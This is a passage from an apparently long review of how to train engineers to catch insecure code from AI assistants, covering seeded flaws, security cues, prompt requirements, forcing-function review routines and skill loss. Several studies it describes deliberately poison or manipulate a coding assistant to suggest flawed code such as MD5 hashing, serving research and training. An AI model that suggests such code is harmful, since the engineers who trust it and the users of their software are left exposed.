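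Only one of the 12 ratings differed significantly. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion, with an average of 1.93 against 2.37. Researchers who test 12 independent ratings with no real differences still have nearly an even chance of finding at least one significant result. The paper also gives an effect size of 2.53 on a measure that can't go above 1, so at least one figure is wrong. Frazier and Damevski write that the InjectEd group gave consistently higher ratings for learning, but in their table the textbook group rated its understanding and confidence slightly higher.

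The students' comments were more positive, and several said the planted flaw made them think differently about their code. But the researchers never asked anyone to find a flaw or write a secure version, so the trial can't show whether students learned more from their own code than from a textbook.

Practice with deliberately flawed code may suit companies better than classrooms. An access-control exercise set in an invented application must first explain who may edit which record, which more or less gives away the answer. Engineers already know the rules of the product they work on, so a flaw planted in a private copy of its code could test whether they apply them. They will also encounter an AI assistant's real mistakes in the same codebase.

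### Suspicion without judgement

An exercise in which the tool keeps failing may teach people to distrust it without helping them tell good code from bad. Bifröst can't rule this out, because it measured distrust and both of its tasks had flawed answers. The operator experiments offer some reassurance, because an early failure led Reichenbach's students to check more. When the aid later gave correct diagnoses, these students looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify them, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no measurably longer to decide. However, the researchers don't report how often anyone rejected a correct diagnosis.

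It is also unclear how far distrust spreads. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, it stayed with the function that had failed. They consider this desirable because a person who distrusts only the unreliable part of a system can still benefit from the rest. However, they note that Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to others. Both outcomes have drawbacks for a training course. Engineers may reject good code if their distrust spreads, but if it doesn't, an exercise on encryption may leave them just as careless about access rules.

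The simplest precaution is to include plenty of sound code that closely resembles the flawed code. For example, a sound endpoint that takes the user's identity from the session could appear beside a flawed one that takes it from the request.

### Deceiving the learners

Bifröst depended on deception, since students who knew about the poisoned model would have looked for flaws. An ethics board approved the study, participation was voluntary and had no effect on grades, and the report explained the deception afterwards. A company that secretly altered its engineers' assistant would have to create such safeguards itself. The engineers might well resent the deception and might become less willing to tell the security team about their own mistakes. A planted flaw could also reach the product if somebody copied the code elsewhere.

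Training seems to need less deception than measurement does. Bahner and Reichenbach both warned their participants that the aid could be wrong, and experiencing a failure still changed their behavior. The Auckland students also knew that mistakes were likely. A company could announce that an exercise will contain planted flaws without saying where they are. It would need to hide the purpose only to test whether engineers check code unprompted, and it could get their general consent to such tests in advance.

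### How long the effect might last

The operator experiments tested people within hours of the failure. In Reichenbach's experiment, trust fell sharply after the early mistake, then recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but it didn't reach the other group's level. Checking stayed higher throughout the two-hour session. That is encouraging, because behaviour matters more than trust, but two hours is a short time. A developer who does the exercise in January may accept thousands of working suggestions by June, and each one gives them a little more reason to check less carefully.

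Short exercises repeated throughout the year are probably a better use of time than one long day. None of the programming studies followed learners for even a week, so there is no evidence on how often a team would need the exercises.

### Flaws that current models seldom produce

Seeded flaws tend to be easy to plant and explain, but they aren't necessarily common. ECB mode, for example, is a well-known mistake that appears on a single line. Cryptographic algorithms were among the models' strongest areas in Veracode's tests, so an engineer who learns from Bifröst to look for ECB will be watching for a mistake that current assistants avoid fairly often. CodeGen and GPT-4o-mini are also much weaker than the tools engineers use in late 2026, whose flawed code may look more polished and spread its mistakes over several files.

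People seem to learn caution about the particular failures they have met, so exercises built on the wrong flaws could lose most of their benefit. The assistant the team already uses is a better source of flaws than a deliberately poisoned model. An instructor can give it ordinary feature requests from the team's backlog, collect the insecure answers, and build exercises from those together with some of its secure answers. This takes more work and has to be repeated when the vendor releases a new version, but the flaws are real, so engineers can't dismiss them as the behaviour of a sabotaged tool.

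### Professional engineers

All the participants in these training experiments were students. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots also showed automation bias, so expertise doesn't make people immune, but that study doesn't show whether professionals respond to the training. Oh and colleagues did test professional developers with a poisoned assistant, but they measured the danger, not whether the experience made anyone more careful. None of these studies tested whether working engineers who practise on seeded flaws later accept fewer insecure suggestions from an ordinary assistant.

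Professionals have usually seen their AI assistant fail many times, so a seeded flaw might teach them very little. In Bahner's experiment, people who had already met one miss of their own did about as well as those who had trained with misses, and the same may be true of developers. But the failures that developers see are mostly crashes, failed tests and misunderstood requests. If people become cautious only about the kinds of failure they have met, years of fixing broken code would not make them check the security of code that works, and a seeded security flaw could teach them more. Bappy's engineers fit this explanation better, since most of them were wary of AI code and still missed its security flaws.

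## Security instructions, warnings and prompts at the moment of coding

Engineers often know a security rule but don't think of it while they are coding, which is one source of the prompting gap. The simplest remedy is to remind them about security during the task. The idea predates AI assistants. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) report in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* that none of the computer science students in their 2017 and 2018 experiments stored passwords securely unless the researchers asked them to.

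### Kinds of cue

A security instruction to the developer is part of the assignment. For the profile endpoint, a team lead could add a line to the work ticket saying that users may edit only their own profiles. The developer still has to turn that line into code, a prompt or a test.

A warning appears on the AI's output, for example beside the line that reads the account number from the request body. It can point to the exact problem, but by then the developer already has code that runs, and accepting that the warning is right means more work.

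A guideline is a document that people can consult, such as OWASP's advice on storing passwords. It contains the answer but helps only those who open it and can apply it to their own program.

Developers can give the model security requirements in the prompt. If a developer asks for an endpoint that takes the user's identity from the session, the model may write safe code even if the developer would not have spotted the unsafe version in review.

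Developers who receive security instructions often don't include them as requirements in their prompts. In the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, most developers never mentioned security to the assistant.

### Why MD5 is unfit for passwords

The main experiments on cues use password storage as their task. A well-built website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash function turns the password into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly turn back. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

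An attacker who steals a database of hashed passwords can hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches, so the protection depends on how long each guess takes. MD5 is a hash function designed to be fast, which makes it a poor choice for passwords. *CVE-2024-56516* (2024), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, about a program that hashed passwords with MD5, warns that attackers can easily crack such hashes on modern hardware.

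Suppose an attacker has a list of ten billion likely passwords and a machine that computes ten billion MD5 hashes a second. Hashing the whole list with MD5 takes one second. Bcrypt, a function designed for passwords, repeats its work many times to slow each guess down. If the same machine computes only 10,000 bcrypt hashes a second, the list takes a million seconds, or about twelve days. Without a salt, the attacker can use one pass through the list against every account. A salt is a random value that the site adds to each password before hashing it, so the attacker has to start again for every user.

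SHA-256 is newer than MD5 and lacks its other known weaknesses, but it is also fast. Replacing MD5 with a single round of SHA-256 therefore fixes very little, even though the choice sounds modern.

### Warnings about a manipulated assistant

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested cues against an AI assistant they had manipulated to give bad advice. They hired 76 freelance developers for an online password-storage task and divided them among four conditions. In three of these, developers worked with the assistant, which resembled ChatGPT and suggested MD5. The cues were prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from OWASP and NIST, the American standards agency.

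The researchers report that all of these cues made developers more aware of security. But 32% of the developers who received a notice about the insecure recommendation still accepted weak code from the assistant, mistakenly thinking it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

These developers probably couldn't judge for themselves whether the warning or the assistant was right. Forgetfulness can't explain this result, because they had just received a reminder. A warning that gave the reason and named a replacement might work better, since it would supply some of the knowledge they lacked.

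The 32% figure shows that warnings leave a serious gap, but it doesn't measure how much they help. Some of the other 68% would have rejected MD5 without a warning, so the benefit depends on how many developers accept the same suggestion when nobody warns them. Awareness is also a weaker outcome than secure code, because some developers knew about the problem and still accepted the suggestion.

### Asking developers to store passwords securely

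Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, studied instructions with assistants that nobody had tampered with. In both of their experiments, participants had to finish the registration feature of a social network written in Java. Some heard an extra sentence asking them to use an AI tool of their choice, and some heard one asking them to make sure that the program stored the user's password securely. Others heard both sentences or neither. Everyone could use any source on the internet.

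The larger experiment took place in 2024 with 80 Upwork freelancers, who averaged nearly seven years of Java experience. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to each group and scored their password storage from 0 to 7. A score of 6 meets the industry standard, which requires a slow, salted hash. The seventh point is for hash functions that also need a lot of memory for each guess. The researchers then asked anyone who had submitted a program that left passwords unprotected to revise it and store them securely.

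| | Neither sentence | Use AI | Store securely | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first version | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| First version scored 6 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Average score, final version | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Final version scored 6 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Both groups that heard the security sentence scored significantly higher at first than both groups that didn't. This is the strongest evidence in this area that a cue changes the code, because the researchers assigned the sentence at random and scored what developers submitted. Developers underestimated how much they needed the sentence. Of the 40 who heard it, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it, but only six of the 40 who didn't hear it hashed the passwords in their first version.

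The follow-up request is the best test of whether developers only needed reminding. In the group that had heard neither sentence, 15 developers submitted unprotected passwords, and nine of them reached the industry standard after the request. Those nine either already knew how to do it or could find out quickly. But of the 41 developers who received the request across all four groups, six declined to change anything. All six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and three of them were sure that it was encryption. The request failed with them for the same reason that the warning failed with a third of the developers in the MD5 study.

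Asking for security late seems to work at least as well as asking early, since the group given no security instruction at first finished with the highest average. The comparison slightly favours the late request, though, because only developers who had left passwords unprotected received it. Someone who was asked for security at the start and used a single round of SHA-256 was not asked to improve it. A late request also requires somebody to inspect the program first, which a busy team may not do.

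### How students used the assistants' advice

For the smaller experiment, Yardim and colleagues recorded the screens of 21 computer science students in a laboratory in 2023, and the recordings show how the students worked after the cue. Only eight got password storage working, and seven of those were among the ten who had heard the sentence about AI. The assistant mainly helped students finish, which they had to do before they could store passwords securely.

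One student, who had not been asked to consider security, asked ChatGPT about password validation. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt along with several suggestions for making the feature work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt and later told the interviewer that they hadn't thought about security.

An assistant's unrequested security advice often has little visible effect. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, of which 102 mentioned security. ChatGPT raised the subject unasked in 69 of them, and in 14 of those the developer asked a follow-up question about it. Some of the other developers may have followed the advice without replying. But in 49 of the 69 conversations, ChatGPT made only broad remarks, such as a closing reminder to keep privacy in mind, which give a developer little to act on.

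Students who had heard the security sentence did ask about hashing, but some of them gave up on the better answer when it became inconvenient. ChatGPT offered one student bcrypt with a salt. The student couldn't load the bcrypt library, told ChatGPT that adding libraries wasn't possible, and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT supplied unsalted SHA-256, and the student pasted it in. The student had thought of security because of the sentence, but didn't learn from it that the second answer was much worse than the first. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI with security, yet only two checked each piece of code before using it.

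### Did the assistants make passwords safer?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that assistants strengthen the effect of a security instruction. Among the freelancers who were given both instructions, the 13 who used AI averaged 4.6 in their first version, and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9. The difference is statistically significant, but the developers chose whether to use AI. These seven had ignored the instruction to use it, and six of them stored passwords without protection, so they may have been less attentive to instructions in general.

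The other groups' results support this suspicion. Among developers who heard only the security sentence, AI users averaged 4.2 and the rest 3.7. Among those who heard neither sentence, AI users did slightly worse at first (1.0 against 1.4). The paper also credits AI with raising scores above those in the 2019 freelancer study, but in the group that heard neither sentence, developers without AI had the higher average, so AI can't explain that group's improvement.

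The researchers also say that the request to use AI didn't weaken the security instruction. The group that heard both scored 0.7 points lower than the group that heard only the security instruction. That difference wasn't significant, but the researchers had chosen the group size to detect large effects, so a moderate loss remains possible.

This estimate of the instruction's effect may be out of date, because these developers used assistants from 2023 and 2024 and current models handle cryptographic tasks fairly well without a reminder.

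The instruction was also unusually specific about which part of the program was at risk. In the Gemini and Copilot experiments, many flaws remained after general requests for attention to security. A team lead who writes "store the password securely" has already identified the security decision and left the developer to carry it out. An equally specific instruction for the profile endpoint would be that only the owner may change a profile, so whoever wrote the ticket would have to think of the attack.

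### Security requirements in the prompt

A developer who reacts to any of these cues will probably mention security in the prompt, so it matters whether that improves the code. Andročec tested this with 100 web application specifications, ranging from a page that greets the visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of mandatory security requirements. This paragraph was the same every time and included salted password hashing, protection against request forgery, secure cookies, and a rule that users may act only on their own records.

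The paragraph cut the average number of scanner findings from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14. After adjusting for other differences, Andročec estimates a reduction of 35%, with no clear difference between the two agents. The reduction was about 40% for simpler applications and 26% to 30% for more complex ones, but this difference is uncertain.

Most of the improvement came from routine protections, such as security headers, safer cookie settings and error messages that reveal less. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings. The scanners also can't determine who should be allowed to edit which record, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the paragraph would have fixed the profile endpoint.

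The agents also treated the requirements as a list of features to build. In 38 pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the security paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of the versions without it. This helps explain why the paragraph doubled the number of third-party packages. It also makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify, because the two versions differed in features and prompt length as well as in the request for security. Andročec suggests testing a paragraph of equal length on another subject.

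All the additional high-severity warnings about packages in the Node.js applications traced back to three packages, including a common bcrypt library that brings in many others when it is installed. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. Twelve applications used only alternatives that do the same jobs without the extra installation steps, and none of them had a high-severity warning. Andročec found this pattern after the experiment, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so it needs further research. A developer could easily act on it by naming the library in the prompt as well as the protection.

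Earlier studies of security prompts disagree. Andročec cites one by Kharma and colleagues in which prompting changed the kinds of flaws models produced but didn't significantly reduce their number. In SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for existing open-source projects, hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem, and only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure. Andročec's explanation is that a security paragraph helps most when an agent is choosing the settings of a new application. Most professional work adds to existing code, where someone has already made those choices, so a team should expect less than a 35% improvement from the same paragraph.

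### The OpenSSF guide

In September 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published advice on writing such requirements, the *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*. Avishay Balter of Microsoft led the work, with contributors from companies including Google and Red Hat. In the announcement, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter recommends giving the assistant clear, careful instructions that focus on security, because bad prompts are more likely to produce insecure code. According to the trade publication The Stack, the guide covers the security of the application's own code, the safety of its software supply chain, and platform- or language-specific considerations.

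The section on the supply chain is sensible given Andročec's findings. A prompt that asks only for secure application code can lead an agent to install more packages, and developers seldom read the package list as closely as the code. Balter's claim that good instructions can "greatly increase" the chance of secure code is stronger than the evidence, which shows a moderate benefit for new applications and mixed results elsewhere.

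### A short lesson in prompting

If developers need to write better prompts, a company will want to know how long the training takes and whether they remember it. The best evidence comes from outside security. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught students to write prompts that help them learn, such as requests for hints instead of the solution. They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four lessons, and 431 completed every stage.

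One group received the shortest lesson, a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. A second group read three comics in which a student wrote a good prompt. A third group worked through the same situations and chose the best option for each part of the prompt. The last group chose the options and then wrote each part in their own words, with automatic feedback until the part was complete. The researchers scored prompts on six parts, including what the student already knows and what the AI must not reveal. The gains below are in percentage points of the maximum score.

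| Lesson | Typical time | Gain straight afterwards | Gain after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 minute | 8 | 6 |
| Reading examples | 3 minutes | 39 | 15 |
| Choosing options | 11 minutes | 45 | 17 |
| Choosing and writing | 37 minutes | 51 | 24 |

Writing with feedback had the most lasting effect, although students in that group also lost more than half of their initial gain. Reading examples was very efficient at first, but students later lost much of what they had learned. Their average score for telling the AI what role to play rose by 48 points, but six weeks later it was only five points above its starting level. All the students took a lesson, so the reminder's small gain could partly come from practice with the test or several more weeks at university. The differences between lessons are more reliable because the researchers assigned the lessons at random.

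A security lesson may not produce similar gains. Students in this study could improve by learning a form that suits almost any question, but security requirements depend on the feature. Someone who learns to write "only the logged-in owner may change this profile" still has to work out the rule for a shared calendar.

The test also told students what kind of prompt to write. On the final examination, they read about a classmate's problem and had to write a prompt that would help the classmate learn. The security equivalent would be asking engineers to write a secure prompt, which nobody reminds them to do at work. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured whether students could write a good prompt on request, and only a questionnaire covered what they did on their own. Students in all four groups reported using AI for learning more than once a week on average. The students who had only read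 the reminder reported the most use, so better test performance didn't translate into more reported use.

### Whether cues keep working

Warnings may become less effective when developers see them every day. None of these experiments can show whether this happens, because each showed its cues within a single task. Older research on automation gives reason for concern, since Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system that would have helped them.

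False alarms are hard to avoid when most suggestions are harmless. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them insecure, and a warning system flags 80% of the insecure ones and 10% of the others. It produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten warnings are false, and ignoring them starts to seem reasonable to developers. A team could reserve warnings for a few serious and easily recognised flaws, such as using MD5 for passwords, and accept that the system will miss others.

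Repetition might also help. A developer who reads the same security requirement in every ticket for a year could start to think of it unprompted, or could come to rely on the ticket instead. A company could find out which by leaving the requirement off some randomly chosen tickets and checking the code. If the reminder works only while it is present, it can still be useful, but the company shouldn't expect it to help an engineer who moves to a team that doesn't use it.

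### A standing instruction file

Many assistants can read a file of standing instructions before every request, and Andročec recommends putting security requirements in such files. If a requirement applies to nearly every feature, a company probably shouldn't teach engineers to write it out each time. The file supplies it even when an engineer is rushing to meet a deadline or has never heard of request forgery. Andročec's paragraph was in effect such a file, and it helped without any developer taking part.

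A fixed instruction file is less useful for rules that apply to only one feature. It can include the general rule that users may act only on their own records, but someone who understands the product has to decide whether a manager may edit an employee's profile, or whether a shared document has one owner or several, and put that in the prompt.

A file also needs people who understand it to choose the requirements, notice when an agent adds a login system to a page that doesn't need one, and update the list of approved libraries. Engineers who assume the file has taken care of security may check the output less, which would be a new omission error. No experiment here measured that.

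A company's training should reflect how work is divided between the file and the engineer. Memorising that passwords need a slow, salted hash is less useful once every prompt contains that requirement. Engineers would gain more from practice at stating who may do what in the feature they are building, and noticing when an assistant has replaced a secure answer with an easier one, as ChatGPT did for the student who couldn't load bcrypt.

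## Review exercises that require a judgement before accepting AI code

Instructions can make an engineer aware of a security requirement, but someone still has to decide whether the code meets it. The engineers Bappy and colleagues observed left that decision until they reviewed the code, and few made it well. A cognitive forcing function changes the order of a review so that people have to think for themselves before they accept the machine's advice, or sometimes before they see it. A course can teach engineers to follow this order out of habit, although nearly all the evidence comes from software that enforced it.

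### From forcing function to habit

Doctors used forcing functions before software designers did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples. The theory is that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and analyse a problem only when something prompts them to. A forcing function prompts them by interrupting the shortcut at the moment of decision. An explanation beside the AI's advice often isn't enough of a prompt, because people may take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent without checking what it says.

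Buçinca and colleagues distinguish forcing functions from education, which warns people about bias in advance. They cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did. This is a problem for course designers because a tool can hide the AI's explanation until the engineer has typed a verdict, but a course can't enforce that order once engineers are back at work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests forcing functions that would require developers to evaluate and justify a decision before accepting code. It bases this suggestion on research on AI-assisted decisions in general.

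Teams can teach a routine in which the engineer writes down the security requirements, predicts how someone might attack the feature, reads the code, and records a verdict before opening the AI's explanation. The requirements come first because a missing protection is easy to overlook when reading the code. The engineer writes down the verdict before reading the explanation because people who have read a good explanation can easily believe they would have reached the same conclusion themselves. None of the experiments below tested this whole sequence.

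### The routine applied to a file upload

Suppose an insurance website lets customers attach documents to a claim, and an AI assistant writes this function:

```python
@app.post("/documents")
@login_required
def upload_document():
    file = request.files["file"]
    if not file.filename.endswith((".pdf", ".png")):
        return {"error": "PDF or PNG only"}, 400
    path = os.path.join("static/uploads", file.filename)
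    file.save(path)
    return {"url": "/" + path}
```

Before reading the AI's code, the engineer writes down the requirements: only the customer who uploaded a document and the staff handling the claim may read it, an upload must not change any other file, and the site accepts only PDF and PNG files of up to 10 MB each. If the engineer writes the requirements before asking for the code, the prompt can include them too.

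The engineer predicts attacks by asking what an outsider controls. Here, an outsider controls the file's name, contents and size, and any web address they enter in a browser. An attacker might choose a name that points to another folder, reuse the name of someone else's document, guess a document's address, or send a file big enough to fill the disk.

The engineer can now follow `file.filename` through the code. The browser supplies that name, so an attacker can set it to `../logo.png`, where `..` means the parent folder. The name ends in `.png`, so it passes the check, and the server overwrites the site's logo. If two customers each upload `passport.pdf`, both files get the same path and the second replaces the first. Flask, the web framework in this example, also serves files in the `static` folder to anyone who requests them, so a stranger can download the passport from `/static/uploads/passport.pdf`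 without logging in.

The engineer records a verdict on each requirement:

| Requirement | What the code does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer and claims staff can read a document | Saves it in a public folder | Fails |
| An upload can't change another file | Lets the browser choose the path | Fails |
| PDF and PNG only | Checks the name but not the contents | Partly met |
| At most 10 MB | Sets no limit | Unknown, because the server's settings may set one |

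The engineer's overall verdict is to reject the code, and they also note how sure they are. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry because it shows what to check next.

The engineer waits until this point to ask the assistant to explain the function's security. Suppose it replies that the function requires a login and restricts file types, and that it would be safer with `secure_filename`, a standard helper that removes folder paths from a name. The advice is correct and would protect the logo, but one passport would still overwrite the other, and strangers could still read the remaining one. An engineer who had started with this explanation could easily add the helper and ship the code, which would be an omission error. The table shows the engineer that the first requirement still fails. A sound version would give each file a random name, store it outside the public folder, record who owns it,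 and check the owner at every download.

The comparison can also reveal an attack that the assistant named but the engineer didn't predict, which is worth adding to the next prediction. As with seeded flaws, an instructor should include some upload functions that are secure.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on 199 online workers in the United States. For each picture of a meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

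Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others met one of three forcing functions. They had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. A further group had no AI. Each participant worked under two conditions. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

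| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance on this choice, but people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice did far better than either of the other groups. For the complete answer, which included the replacement, the forcing groups again gave more correct answers when the AI was wrong (9% against 3%), but the difference in overreliance (26% against 30%) was not statistically significant.

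Forcing functions also didn't improve results across all the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing function picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, versus about 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. That gap could be chance, but some of the benefit may have come from people being more willing to disagree with the AI whether or not it was right, which would help less in a codebase where most suggestions are sound.

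The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people pause or think, but it doesn't show that recording a verdict first works better than waiting half a minute.

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their results only partly support this. On average, participants found the forcing functions significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they didn't trust or like them significantly less, or find the task harder. The evidence of dislike comes mainly from correlations between ratings and performance, and from people who enjoy effortful thinking, who benefited most from the forcing functions but liked them less than the plain explanations. If a company asked its engineers to vote on such a routine, those who benefited most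 might vote to drop it.

The experiment tested decisions about food, not software security. Anyone can look at a plate and think again about which food is starchy, but an engineer who doesn't know that a file name can contain a path will gain little from pausing to think. The participants also earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and a wrong answer harmed nobody.

### Questions about an AI's plan

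Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of question works best. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which was either a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. All the groups then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

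The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the "what if" group accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question was better than none. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a second analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and people. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The paper doesn't reconcile this result with its conclusion that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

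People rated the combination of both kinds of question as significantly more helpful than either kind alone, but it didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate. Trainers who choose an exercise by its participant ratings could likewise pick one that doesn't improve accuracy.

This experiment didn't test software security either, but it does suggest a reason to ask specific questions. An engineer can check the answer to "Who can read this file after the upload?", whereas "What is this plan assuming?" is a sensible question about almost anything. Whether specific questions work better for code remains untested.

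### Eighteen developers on a security platform

In software security, the closest match to the routine is a training platform that Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues describe in *Enabling Secure Coding*. In each exercise, developers first read a piece of vulnerable code and mark the flaws they can find alone. The platform then opens a chat with an AI assistant, which they can question about the code and their comments. Afterwards, they revise their comments and then fix the code.

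The researchers tried the platform in March 2025 at a workshop for industry developers, after two days of teaching on secure coding. Of the 19 people at the workshop, 18 took part in the survey and 14 submitted at least one exercise, most of them volunteers with long experience. The platform recorded 74 submissions. After removing duplicates and submissions with no useful chat, the researchers had 28 left, from 13 people.

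In most of these submissions, the chat began with a message such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" or "Find all vulnerabilities". The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, had no list of the answers, so it could not reliably confirm that someone had found everything. A developer who asks for that confirmation and accepts a yes has made an omission error, even if they first tried to review the code alone. It would be better to ask about a particular requirement, such as whether a logged-out visitor can open an uploaded file.

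The rest of the evidence is opinion. Twelve of the 18 agreed that language models improve the detection of vulnerabilities, and 11 agreed that AI-assisted reviews reduce human error. Half chose "trust but verify" to describe their attitude. According to the abstract, AI assistance can reduce errors and uncover more defects, but the paper doesn't report how many flaws the developers found before or after using the chat. The study also had no group that worked without the chat or had it from the start. The researchers allowed other AI services, so developers could have used AI even while the chat was locked.

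A sample this small can show that the procedure is workable and that a habit exists, but not how common the habit is. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, 11 out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 83%.

The platform could produce better evidence without many more people by scoring developers' comments from before and after the chat. Researchers could then count the flaws each developer found alone, the flaws they added after talking to the AI, and the correct findings they dropped because the AI disagreed. Dropped findings would be direct evidence of overreliance. Flaws missed both before and after the chat would suggest that the developer or the model lacked knowledge.

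### Two course designs

University teachers have designed exercises with similar aims. *Beyond AI Delegation* (Haindl, Eigner and Kieseberg, 2026) proposes nine prompt patterns, reusable ways of wording a request so that the AI leaves some of the reasoning to the student, and applies several to a master's course in secure coding.

Students start with a login function that contains an SQL injection flaw. They tell the AI to ask them questions, one at a time, until they can name the flaw and its location. They then have it compare three fixes, and they justify their choice in writing. Finally, they repair the code with the AI, which must explain why each change makes the code more secure. The teacher grades the chat log, the justification, the repaired code, and a description of the change that a colleague could act on.

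Haindl and colleagues have no outcome data for this design. They tried the patterns in a research methods course but didn't measure learning, and they plan to evaluate the secure-coding course later. The first activity fits the forcing idea well because students have to answer from the code before they learn what is wrong. The second fits less well because students see the AI's comparison before forming their own view. A teacher could fix that by having them choose a repair and give a reason before opening the comparison.

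Haindl and colleagues also say the assessment covers things "the AI cannot meaningfully fake". That seems too confident, because a student could ask a second assistant to answer the first one's questions and write the justification. A short conversation in which the student explains the flaw without a computer would be harder to fake.

AI-Lab, an exercise from Purdue University, has reached far more students. Dickey, Kuperus and colleagues ran it in four courses during 2024 and described it in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025). After a short orientation, students spent a class of 50 to 80 minutes criticising AI answers on course topics. The teachers had picked topics on which the AI tends to give plausible but faulty answers. Students then used AI on a homework task and wrote about what they had checked and where the AI failed. In two of the courses, they had to keep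 using the AI until it failed.

More than 800 students completed surveys both before and after the exercise. In the three computer science courses, students became more comfortable using AI for conceptual questions, debugging and homework. They reported using it more for debugging, but no more for homework or projects. In focus groups, some students said they had become more sceptical of its answers.

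Greater comfort could reflect better judgement, because students who know where a tool fails may reasonably relax about the rest, but it could equally reflect worse judgement. The surveys measured what students felt and said they did, and nobody tested whether they had become better at finding errors. The exercise also covered subjects such as graph algorithms, not security.

### Practice without AI

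These exercises all assume that engineers can still judge code when they stop to think. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that developers who delegate more of their programming may gradually lose the skills to assess security-critical code. Bainbridge made a similar prediction about plant operators.

The best-known experiment on the subject comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two coding tasks to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could read Trio code, find errors in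 it and explain the library's main ideas.

The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a fairly large and statistically significant difference (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), and didn't finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result isn't only about beginners.

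Developers in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 39% |
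| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 24% |

The table suggests that thinking about the code is what matters, regardless of who types it. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose these patterns themselves. Those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The six patterns also split half of a small sample, leaving very few people in each.

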